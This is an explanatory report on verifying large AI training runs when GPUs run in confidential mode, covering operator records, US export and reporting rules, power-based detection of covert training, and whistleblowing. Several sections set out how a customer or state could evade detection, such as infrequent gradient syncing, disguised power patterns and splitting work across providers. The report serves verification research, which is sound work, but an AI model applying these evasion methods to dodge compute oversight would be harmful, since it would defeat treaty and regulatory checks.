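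A state could even try the laboratory attacks on GPUs, which vendors exclude from their threat models. The risk of destroying the chip would deter a cloud employee, but a government with 8,000 GPUs could accept losing 50 of them.

One government may physically control the machines while another has influence over the vendor. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are American companies, so the United States is best placed to coerce them. *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (Sardar, 2026) gives Europe as an example of a region that has to trust foreign chip makers. A European or Asian government could open the servers on its territory but would have more trouble getting a false certificate from NVIDIA. The United States could do both for data centres on its own soil, so signatures from the chips there would add little to its own claim that it was complying.

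## What can an operator still see without breaking the protection?

An honest operator, which would not tap its customers' memory or attack its own processors, still has records of what it sold, counts of the data crossing its network and storage, and some traces that confidential mode leaves on the host. These don't reveal the model or the training data, but the operator can often use them to distinguish a large training run from a chatbot, mainly because thousands of GPUs training one model have to exchange huge amounts of data over its network.

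### Business records

Cloud companies need to know whom to bill and for what. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) reports that providers already collect customers' names, payment details and IP addresses, and record the hardware each customer requests and the hours it uses. The report draws on a review of providers' privacy policies and interviews with staff at several of them. A customer can lie about its identity, for example by renting through a shell company, but it can't easily falsify the number of GPUs or hours because the operator allocates the machines itself.

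These two numbers limit how much training the customer could have done. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate *compute accounting*. If the 8,000 H100s in the earlier example ran at their full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic for all 30 days, they would perform

8,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

No real workload reaches that speed, although switching to 8-bit arithmetic would double the limit. The operator can therefore rule out a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report. Heim and colleagues estimate that such a run would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, it would take about 32,000, which is still four times as many GPUs as in that example, running for three times as long.

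How a customer wants its servers arranged also suggests what it will use them for. Training one model on 8,000 GPUs requires a fast network connecting all of them. A company running a chatbot can use many separate copies, each on one server or a small group, and may prefer to spread them across regions to be near its users. A customer that insists on 1,000 servers in one building with the fastest available network probably wants to train a model, or at least to have the option.

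### Network and storage records

The customer can encrypt all the data it sends between servers, but the operator's switches still have to read each packet's destination address to deliver it. They also count the bytes that pass through each port. The operator can therefore see which servers communicate, when, and how much they send. It can see this even if the customer rents bare-metal servers, because the operator still owns the network.

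In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, each GPU sent about 35 GB per training step to combine its gradients with those of other servers, or 280 GB per server. If a step takes 3.5 seconds, each server sends an average of 80 GB per second, in bursts that repeat across all 1,000 servers at once.

Sending a chatbot's answers produces far less traffic than training. If each server generates 20,000 tokens per second, and each token takes up 200 bytes after formatting and encryption, the server sends 4 MB per second, one twenty-thousandth as much as in training. Chatbots can produce heavier traffic inside the data centre, because some operators of large models process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, passing gigabytes of intermediate results between them. But the timing of these transfers depends on users' requests, so they don't make all 1,000 servers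 send data at the same moments.

Destinations outside the data centre are less reliable evidence. A public chatbot might have connections from millions of addresses, but its owner could route them all through a gateway elsewhere, so the operator would see only one destination. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to communicate little with the internet, but a customer could disguise that by sending itself fake questions. At 4 MB per second per server, fake answers for the whole cluster would need about 32 gigabits per second, less than a tenth of the capacity of one of its 400-gigabit network cards. Hiding the gradients would be much harder, because the servers need to exchange them to train efficiently.

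Storage records show a similar difference. Each server running a chatbot based on the same model reads 140 GB of weights at startup and little afterward. A training run reads text throughout the month, about 47 TB in this example. It also writes checkpoints, which include extra numbers that the training program keeps for each weight and might take up 1 TB each. Encryption hides the contents of a checkpoint, but the operator can still see that a terabyte is written every few hours.

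### Traces on the host

The host carries every message between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU, so it can see some of their sizes and timing without decrypting them. Gu and colleagues looked for such leaks on an H100.

The most detailed leak comes from the queues through which the driver sends commands to the GPU System Processor. Each command has an encrypted body but a plaintext header. The headers are easy to find because the driver keeps a list of 129 memory addresses that lead to the queues, and the first entry is the list's own address. The host can check memory one 4,096-byte page at a time until it finds a page that begins with its own address. From there it can see when the driver sends a command and how many pieces the command occupies. For commands with more than one piece, Gu and colleagues think this is enough to infer their type with high accuracy.

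A host could tell large transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor from small ones by timing them. When the researchers measured these transfers, those of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. However, customers' training data takes a different route. Even if all 4,394 transfers that the researchers recorded had been 4,096 bytes, they would have contained only 18 MB, compared with 140 GB of weights in the 70-billion-parameter model.

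The host can also tell when a program frees GPU memory, because it can see the driver's wiping commands. The signals that report the end of each wipe are unprotected, so a hostile host could both read and alter them. The host can also see a value that changes whenever the GPU records a memory fault, which usually means a program has a bug.

These leaks are worth fixing, but they reveal very little about what a workload is for. They might show that a program has started, reserved memory, crashed or finished. Training programs and chatbot servers both tend to reserve most of a GPU's memory at the start and keep it, so even the wiping commands would look much the same for both. Gu and colleagues did not try to identify workloads from any of these traces.

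The volume of ordinary data passing through the staging buffer could be more useful. AES-GCM hides the contents of a message but not its length. As of August 2025, the customer's gradients also passed through this buffer on their way to the network. A host that measured this traffic would probably find the same huge bursts that appear at the network switches. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Gu and colleagues could not assess what this route leaks because parts of CUDA are closed-source.

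### What the operator can no longer inspect

Without confidential mode, an operator could search a virtual machine's memory for particular programs. Google already offers this as a service called VM Threat Detection. According to Google Cloud's documentation, it scans each virtual machine from the hypervisor when the machine starts and every 30 minutes after that, without pausing it or installing anything inside. To find cryptocurrency miners, the service compares running programs with known mining software, using application names, hashes of memory pages and the processor's performance counters. It also looks for malware that has tampered with the operating system.

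Google's VM Threat Detection can't scan confidential virtual machines because the processor encrypts their memory, according to the documentation. When Google launched the service, it also presented this exclusion as a promise to customers, writing in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, "We never process memory in VMTD from Confidential nodes." A separate daily scan for malware on disks doesn't cover disks encrypted with keys that the customer supplies or manages.

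VM Threat Detection doesn't scan for AI training, and customers can turn it off. But an operator could use the same method to recognise common training software, and confidential mode prevents this. Customers also lose some protection, because Google's scanner won't detect a criminal who breaks into a confidential virtual machine and uses it to mine cryptocurrency. The customer has to run its own security software inside the virtual machine instead.

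The loss matters most in unusual cases. Heim and colleagues write that providers read customers' data only when they have permission, need to keep their systems working, or are legally compelled. With confidential mode on, a court could still order the operator to hand over a copy of a server's memory, but the copy would be encrypted. Heim and colleagues see this as an advantage because foreign customers may accept international oversight more readily if the host government can't use it to take their secrets.

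Operators also lose most of their view of how busy the GPUs are. They normally get utilisation figures from NVIDIA's driver, but in confidential mode the driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine. They can't use the chip's performance counters instead, because the H100 turns those off in this mode, as Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* notes.

NVIDIA says the server's management controller can still read general information about the GPU's health, but it is unclear from the public documents whether this includes a utilisation percentage. An operator could find out by testing one of its own machines. Even without that figure, an operator could roughly estimate how hard a server is working from the electricity it uses.

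### Cloud providers as regulatory intermediaries

Heim and colleagues propose that companies renting out large amounts of computing power take on a role similar to that of banks, which check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments to the authorities. Providers would secure their data centres, keep records, check customers' claims and cut off customers who break the rules. The proposal covers only customers with enough hardware to train frontier models, which would keep the number of checks small.

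To check a claim, the provider would first confirm who the customer is and ask what it plans to run. It would then compare the answer with technical data about the workload and investigate any mismatch. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably recognise large-scale training and inference this way, but can't currently verify finer details, such as which dataset a customer used, without seeing its code or data.

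They wrote in March 2024, when few customers used GPUs in confidential mode. The table lists the kinds of data they identified and whether an operator would still have each kind.

| Kind of data | Examples | Available in confidential mode? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment details, IP addresses | Yes |
| Billing | Number and type of GPUs, hours used | Yes |
| Cluster | Network traffic between servers, power use | Yes |
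| Server | Use of GPU cores and GPU memory bandwidth | Mostly not |
| Workload | Code, data and settings | Only if the customer provides evidence |

Some of the best evidence that workload classification works depends on data that confidential mode hides. Heim and colleagues cite measurements taken inside servers at MIT from over 3,000 GPU workloads. Researchers used them to train software that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. A provider whose customers used confidential mode would have to rely on network traffic and power instead.

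Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large rentals, of which ten are undeclared training runs, and its software wrongly flags 5% of the others. The software would raise about 50 false alarms and find at most ten real cases. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, on few types of hardware. Real customers' workloads vary more, and some customers would try to avoid detection. They could use less efficient algorithms or unusual number formats, though this would make the run slower or more expensive.

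A customer could also split its training among several providers so that none of them sees a suspicious amount of computation. Heim and colleagues argue that this is difficult for frontier models. If the legal threshold is slightly above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs ten times as much computation, the customer would have to find more than ten providers with enough GPUs. This argument is weaker for smaller models, and it depends on regulators keeping the threshold up to date.

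The proposal works best when the provider and the customer are independent companies. Many AI developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the companies that do, which gives both sides a reason to hide a violation. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections and whistleblower protection in these cases. The same problem would arise under a treaty if a government controlled both the operator and the customer, because the operator could falsify its billing and network records.

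### What US rules require providers to report

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule similar to part of this scheme. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records about them, and tell the government when one of them trained a large AI model that someone could use for cyberattacks.

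The rule doesn't appear to have taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as proposed, based on a text collected in March 2025, and there is no sign of a final version since. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI reporting requirement. If the government adopted the rule, providers would have trouble applying that requirement to customers in confidential mode, because they would have to infer training from indirect evidence or ask the customer.

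The United States has since regulated remote access through export controls instead. In January 2026 it attached conditions to licences for selling certain chips to China. According to the Federal Register (2026), the recipient must check its customers' identities to prevent unauthorised remote use. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must give the government lists of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

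A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by using data centres in third countries (BIS (2026)). Until then, American export controls had not barred data centres from giving such customers remote access, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

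The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

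The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. If the customer in the example had a Chinese parent company, the threshold would apply, and the 8,000 GPUs would exceed it more than tenfold. Operators that link several data centres have to count them together.

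Confidential mode hardly interferes with this rule, because the rule depends on who the customer is and how much hardware the customer uses. A treaty could set similar limits without requiring anyone to look inside the machines. But a limit that applied only to training would require evidence about the workload.

### Which records would fit the chatbot?

The customer with 8,000 GPUs says it is serving a chatbot, and the operator wants to check this claim against its own records. If the customer doesn't try to disguise its work, those records should look quite different depending on whether the claim is true.

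| Record | Chatbot | Training the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Network layout | Separate servers or small groups would do | All 1,000 servers on one fast network |
| Traffic with the outside | Rises and falls with users' waking hours | Little, or unrelated to the time of day |
| Traffic between servers | Light, or in response to requests | About 80 GB per second from each server, in synchronised bursts |
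| Reading from storage | 140 GB per server at the start, then little | New text throughout the month |
| Writing to storage | Mostly logs and saved conversations | About 1 TB at regular intervals |
| When one server fails | The others keep answering | All servers stop, then reload the last checkpoint |

The price and the number of GPU-hours would be the same in both columns. The traffic between servers is the strongest evidence, because the difference is so large and because the customer would have to change how it trains to hide it. With 1,000 servers, something will also probably break several times during the month. If every server stops when that happens, it suggests training, since a chatbot would not need to stop everywhere at once.

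A customer that wanted to hide its training could combine gradients only once every 500 steps, though this might make the model worse. Average traffic would then fall to roughly 0.3 GB per second per server. That is still about 70 times the traffic from the chatbot's answers, but the customer could plausibly explain it as data passing between groups of chatbot servers.

Reinforcement learning would be harder to recognise, because most of the servers would be generating text, as they would for a chatbot, and the customer could fake a chatbot's outside traffic. The operator might notice the servers receiving new 140 GB copies of the weights, perhaps every few minutes, whereas a chatbot can use the same weights for weeks. That would be a good reason to ask the customer for an explanation, but the operator's records alone wouldn't prove that the customer was training a model.

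## Can power measurements reveal training that encryption hides?

Measuring power use is another way to check the chatbot claim. Confidential mode hides the contents of a calculation but not the power it takes, and large training runs usually draw power in a regular rhythm. In 2026, three research teams showed that software could recognise training from power and related readings. Two measured real GPUs, at most eight at a time, and the third simulated a whole data centre. None reports testing GPUs in confidential mode.

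### Why training has a rhythm

A chip uses energy each time its transistors switch, and multiplying numbers requires switching them. An H100 computes on plaintext even in confidential mode, so the arithmetic takes the same work as in normal mode.

In a large training run, power rises and falls with each step. The GPUs draw close to full power while they calculate gradients. Power drops while they exchange those gradients, because their arithmetic units are mostly idle, and rises again once they have updated the weights and started the next step. No GPU can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that this makes the power draw of thousands of GPUs rise and fall together instead of averaging out.

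Estimates of the power swing vary. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model a cycle of about a second in which the calculating phase takes up 55% to 80% of the time and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, reports that large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes the exchange as a brief spike in power. Detection depends mainly on the pattern repeating, and either a drop or a spike would repeat once per step.

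The 8,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 5.6 megawatts at their rated 700 watts each. A 30% drop every few seconds would be a drop of about 1.7 megawatts each time.

A chatbot has no such cycle. Its servers add and drop requests as users come and go, and nothing synchronises them. If 1,000 servers each vary by the same amount but independently, their combined power swing grows only with the square root of their number, to about 32 times that of one server, compared with 1,000 times in a synchronised training run.

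There is also some evidence from real power grids. Dominion, a power company in Virginia, found a cycle of about 0.40 hertz (one every 2.5 seconds) in a year of grid measurements. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that engineers first mistook it for a stability problem, but it came from the workload in data centres. So a workload's power cycle can be detected on the grid, although Dominion wasn't trying to identify training. According to the paper on SCADA telemetry, a training run that spans several sites should produce the same cycle at each site's substation.

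### Measuring one GPU at a time

The most detailed readings come from right beside the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cables that supply one H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

The researchers recorded the power use of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and of 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting and copying data. They recorded each model's four tasks and each non-AI workload ten times, for a total of 930 recordings. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, then labelled each recording as training, inference or non-AI. It was right 97% of the time on models it hadn't seen before, while always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

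Training stood out mostly during the weight update, when the GPU spends much of its time moving numbers in and out of memory and draws less power. The probe was also much faster than necessary, since accuracy was still about 95% with only 38,000 readings a second.

The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, though. A chatbot also spends much of its time generating answers, which puts different demands on the GPU. Prompt processing is more like training than generation is, so a real chatbot might be easier to tell apart from training, but Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test one.

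*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine readings NVIDIA GPUs already report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari took each reading once a second in 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows as training or not training, and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows without training. It got more than 99% right on each type of GPU when it had learned only from the other eight.

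These readings cost almost nothing to collect, but an operator who controls the software that reports them could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their method needs tamper-resistant hardware and signed readings before anyone can rely on it against a dishonest operator.

Confidential mode creates a similar problem for an honest operator. Rahman and Tajdari imagine cloud companies using the readings to check on their customers, but in confidential mode the operator would have to get those readings from the customer, who could alter them first.

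A probe avoids this because it doesn't rely on the GPU's software. But someone would have to fit probes to all 8,000 GPUs, or at least to a random sample, and stop the operator from tampering with the probes.

### One meter for the whole building

A meter on the building's power supply would be simpler to install and guard than a probe, but it would miss some of the fast changes a probe can measure, because the power supplies inside the servers smooth them out. Cheerla and Yogarathnam put the shortest change measurable for a whole facility at roughly 50 milliseconds. A training step usually takes much longer than that, so the meter should still detect the power pattern that repeats with each step.

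Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea on simulated data because they had no recordings from a real facility. They based the training runs on Ko and Zhu's model, with 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second, and wrote their own model of inference. In each simulated data centre, one workload used 90% of the peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector's task was to classify the main workload as training or inference.

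Real training runs don't keep perfect time, since one overheating GPU or congested cable can slow down all the others. The detector therefore follows the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then looks for a path through the pieces that stays on a strong frequency without jumping around, and gives it a score:

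V = (1/N) × [Σ Lⱼ(kⱼ) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|].

Here N is the number of pieces and kⱼ is the frequency band that the path occupies in piece *j*. Lⱼ(kⱼ) measures how far that band stands out from the others, and λ is the penalty for moving to a neighbouring band. The detector uses the path with the highest score. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of windows, the detector caught every undisguised training run when the rhythm was steady and 96% when it varied the most. The detection rate of a simpler test for one fixed frequency fell from 98% to 59% when the rhythm varied slightly.

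A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it filters out fast changes before taking a reading, it needs about 3.4 readings a second. An ordinary billing meter that records a total every 15 minutes would be too slow.

Equipment installed to protect the grid could weaken the signal. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, an American utility, limits regular power swings at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz to 10 megawatts. The 8,000-GPU run would stay well below that limit. By the same rough estimate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would swing by 21 megawatts, so its operator might have to install batteries to smooth the load. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the batteries and the GPUs in such cases.

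### Three false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute windows:

288 × 0.01 ≈ 3.

A data centre that only served a chatbot would therefore set off about three false alarms a day, or 86 during the 30-day rental. Checking each GPU separately, at Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06% per 30-second window, would produce about 88 false alarms a day per GPU, or about 700,000 a day across 8,000 GPUs.

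A treaty verifier would have to judge the whole run instead of reacting to single windows. Kimpson and colleagues do this with a running total that starts at 1. For each window they estimate *p*, the chance that a window without a large training run would look at least this much like training. They then multiply the total by

1 / (2√p)

and raise an alarm if it passes 1,000.

| Window | *p* | Total multiplied by |
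|---|---|---|
| Typical, without a large training run | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Just suspicious enough for a single-window alarm | 0.01 | 5 |
| More like training than all 5,000 comparison windows | 1/5,001 | 35 |

One false alarm multiplies the total by five, but about five typical windows bring it back down. Two windows of the most suspicious kind would raise it to about 1,250, so the detector could catch an obvious training run within ten minutes.

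In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method raised three false alarms. In theory, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1% however long the verifier watches, so a verifier monitoring 1,000 honest data centres would expect to wrongly accuse about one. But the 0.1% limit depends on two assumptions: that real data centres behave like the simulated ones, and that unusual windows don't come in long clusters. The verifier would also first have to calibrate the detector at each site, using readings from periods when it knew no large training run was under way.

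### What a disguise costs

All three teams also tested training that someone had deliberately disguised.

| Study | Detection of disguised training | Cost of the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth | 28–69% of training throughput |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 92% on average, 43–87% for the hardest disguises | Not reported |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 95% of windows in 43 of 46 tests, at least 87% of runs within a day for the strongest disguise | 93–267% more compute for the strongest disguise |

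In the first two studies, the classifier was trained on other disguises but not on the one used to test it. This is a fairer test than using familiar disguises, since a real cheat would probably invent something new. Rahman and Tajdari's average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises was 92%. Gargiulo and Kulp give it as 98.2%, which is the accuracy across all of Rahman and Tajdari's runs.

Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases imitated a cheat who had obtained and studied an earlier version of the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule based on the brief drop in power during a weight update. They chose the rule's threshold so that it caused no new false alarms on their existing recordings, but the rule caused a few when they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others.

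A disguise can also leave traces outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a power meter and found that the parts other than the GPU used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. During some disguised runs, those parts used 180 to 230 watts, and the GPU's own readings didn't show the increase.

Kimpson and colleagues tested two versions of their strongest disguise. One needed 267% more compute to train a model to the same standard, and the detector still caught every run within six hours. The other needed 93% more compute and hid the training better. The detector caught 44% of those runs within an hour and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13%, the evidence wasn't accumulating, so running the same test for longer wouldn't have helped.

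In the earlier example, 93% more compute would lengthen a 30-day run to 58 days and raise its cost from $11.5 million to about $22 million, not counting any slowdown from confidential mode. A government could easily pay that. For a run a hundred times larger, the extra cost would be over a billion dollars, and the additional GPUs might be hard to find.

These overheads are uncertain because Kimpson and colleagues measured them on a model with 30 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 the size of the model in the example. They also tried only a limited number of disguises, and someone with more time and a strong motive might find one with less overhead.

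### Other workloads that look like training

An alarm shows only that power use follows a training-like pattern. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training workloads with regular cycles, and each of their three classifiers labelled at least 97% of each workload's recordings as training. One workload was a non-AI program that repeated a similar cycle, and another was a chatbot receiving requests in regular waves. In a third, the GPU's own power management caused the cycle, an effect they had also observed on a real A100, an older NVIDIA GPU.

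An honest operator could run workloads like these for ordinary reasons. For example, processing a large batch of documents overnight might produce a regular power cycle without any training. A verifier could keep a list of harmless cycles at each site, but would need access to the site to compile one. If a treaty allowed small training runs, the verifier would also have to distinguish permitted runs from forbidden ones.

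The detector might miss some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on language models. It looks for one large run in which all the GPUs work in step, and reinforcement learning doesn't require that. None of the three studies reports testing it.

### Would the rhythm survive confidential mode?

Power measurements probably would reveal training that encryption hides, but nobody seems to have checked. The closest evidence comes from Asad and Grunseid, who measured the average power draw of a B200 while it ran language models with confidential mode on and off.

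| Inference test | Power, mode off | Power, mode on | GPU utilisation, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, 16 requests at once | 577 W | 545 W | 70% and 68% |
| Qwen3-8B with standard software, 64 requests at once | 687 W | 543 W | 74% and 57% |

Power still followed GPU activity. In the second test, it fell sharply because the GPU spent more time waiting for the CPU. Asad and Grunseid again found lower power in confidential mode when training on eight GPUs, because the GPUs waited longer for each other's results. Longer waits might even make the training cycle easier to see, but average power can't show whether they do.

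The slower steps could also push the main frequency below the range a detector searches. In the earlier example, moving the gradients through the staging buffer stretched each step to 3.5 seconds, or 0.29 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues' detector searches from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, so it would just miss that frequency. It might still pick up a multiple of it, and a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer pieces of the recording.

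An operator with a few spare servers could resolve much of this by running the same training job with confidential mode on and off and recording the power supplied each time. The results would also show whether the simulations model the cycle realistically.

### What the meter can't tell

Power is a poor guide to how much computation took place. The energy a GPU uses is roughly

E = r × C + E₀,

where C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation and E₀ covers overheads such as idling and cooling. A meter measures only E. In a companion paper, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that r on an A100 ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format. The same amount of electricity could therefore pay for up to 25 times as many operations.

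Even if the verifier knew which number format the declared work used, an operator could hide extra operations equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity. The researchers couldn't rule out a figure as high as 116%, which can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster format. Further checks reduced the limit to 5.9%, but only under several assumptions. One was that the verifier could observe the GPU's clock speed, and no secure method for doing this is ready for use.

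At full speed, the 8,000 GPUs could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. 41% of that is about 8 × 10²⁴, as many as the entire training run in the example. This is only a rough illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues tested single GPUs and the hidden work was simple arithmetic, not training. Still, an electricity meter wouldn't be enough to enforce a treaty limit on the number of operations.

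A meter on the building's supply also can't identify the model, the training data or the purpose of the run. Training a model for medical research and training one for designing cyberattacks could produce the same rhythm in power use. If the 8,000 GPUs showed a strong training cycle, the verifier would have good reason to doubt the chatbot claim, but it would need other evidence to find out what the customer was training.

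Measurements closer to the chip can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the design of AI models, and even their weights, from physical signals such as magnetic fields. A customer that uses confidential mode to protect its weights would therefore have good reason to object to a fast probe beside every GPU, but much less reason to object to a meter that read the building's electricity supply twice a second.

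## What could a whistleblower still learn, and what could they prove?

Someone who worked on the 8,000-GPU run could report things that a power meter can't measure, including what the model is for and who ordered it. But confidential mode hides the workload from some potential whistleblowers, mainly the operator's administrators.

No published study appears to have measured whether this reduces whistleblowing. Beri and Baker (2026) note in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing exist. The best available approach is to work out who would know what.

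### Eight people around the rental

Suppose the customer is secretly training a model on the 8,000 GPUs and has told the operator it is serving a chatbot. The table shows what eight people could know without attacking the hardware.

| Person | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's technician | Which machines are running, how hot they get and which parts fail | The same |
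| Operator's systems engineer | Anything in the servers' memory, including the training program and weights | When virtual machines start and stop, and how much encrypted data passes through the host |
| Operator's network engineer | Size and timing of traffic between servers, plus its contents if the customer didn't encrypt it | Size and timing only, if the customer encrypts the traffic |
| Operator's account manager | Who is paying, what they rented and what they said it was for | The same |
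| Operator's security analyst | Results of scanning memory for known programs | Network alerts and other records from outside the virtual machine |
| Customer's researchers | The program, data and aims of their part of the work | The same |
| Customer's key holders, who run the service that releases the model's decryption key | Who can decrypt stored files | Also which software received the key, when, and on which machines |
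| Customer's managers | The purpose of the run and what the company told the operator | The same |

The systems engineer and the security analyst lose the most access under confidential mode. They would lose much of that access even without the mode if the customer rented bare-metal servers. The key holders learn more with the mode on, because the key service has to check each machine's software before releasing the key.

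### A smaller circle

The main reason to worry that confidential mode could protect a covert training run from whistleblowers is that it lets only people who work for the customer read the workload. The customer can vet those people, pay them well and watch them closely. When the mode is off, the run's secrecy depends partly on the silence of people whom the customer didn't hire and can't dismiss.

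How much the operator's staff matter depends on how many other people already know. If *n* people know about a violation and each independently has a chance *p* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose *p* is 1%, and 40 of the operator's staff could read the servers' memory with confidential mode off. The customer's team might be 20 people chosen for secrecy, or as large as the team behind GPT-4, for which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted 287 named contributors.

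| People at the customer who know | Mode on | Mode off, one in ten of the 40 finds out | Mode off, all 40 find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 21% | 45% |
| 287 | 94% | 95% | 96% |

These percentages are only illustrations. Colleagues influence each other, and people chosen for a secret project are probably less likely than others to report it. Still, if hundreds of researchers already know about a project, the operator's staff add almost nothing to the chance that someone reports it. They could matter a great deal for a small, secretive project, but only if they would look into it.

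### Would the operator's staff have found out anyway?

Even without confidential mode, administrators often wouldn't look at a customer's workload. Cloud companies promise not to read customers' data, and an administrator with 1,000 healthy servers has little reason to inspect one. Confidential mode matters more when the workload would otherwise be exposed by an event such as a crash that an engineer has to investigate or an automatic scan like Google's search for cryptocurrency miners. No large provider is known to scan for covert AI training, so for now the mode mostly prevents inspections that operators weren't doing.

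Organisations also divided knowledge among their staff long before confidential computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists secrecy measures and small organisations as ways to evade whistleblower schemes. A customer might tell its engineers that the government had approved the run, or give each team only one part of the work. But an administrator who decides that a secrecy rule is protecting a crime can break the rule and copy the evidence. With confidential mode on, the administrator could copy only encrypted data.

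The customer's researchers and data teams still know what they are working on, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the mode matters much. In Beri and Baker's random sample of 30 well-known whistleblowers, at least 90% worked for the organisation responsible, and at least 90% knew the general scope of the wrongdoing. The two clear outsiders were Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who exposed Pacific Gas and Electric. The sample suggests that a cloud operator's staff would rarely be the ones to report a customer.

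The sample comes from lists of famous, successful cases, though, so it may leave out many outsiders whose reports attracted less attention. Beri and Baker also cite a finding by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, that 62% of its whistleblowers were insiders, which means more than a third were not.

Researchers may also know about the training without knowing that it breaks a rule, for example because they believe their company declared it. The cluster operator's account manager may know that the company declared a chatbot, but not know what the GPUs are doing. With confidential mode off, a systems engineer at the operator could notice the contradiction by reading the servers' memory and looking up the account, but if the mode were on, the engineer would need help from someone at the company.

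A project's size is harder to conceal than its purpose. Fortune reported that an Associated Press investigation found the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had grown nearly 200-fold after October 2023. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a secret facility with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s as difficult to hide.

Splitting up the chips creates another problem for the customer. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that a 10²⁶-operation run spread over groups of 16 chips would need about 130 host sites, and each site would bring more people into the secret. They might suspect a violation, but a large order of GPUs is not in itself evidence of one.

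### Microsoft and the Israeli military

An investigation of Microsoft's Azure cloud shows how much people can establish without reading a customer's data. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI services to harm people in Gaza. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents. Microsoft added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

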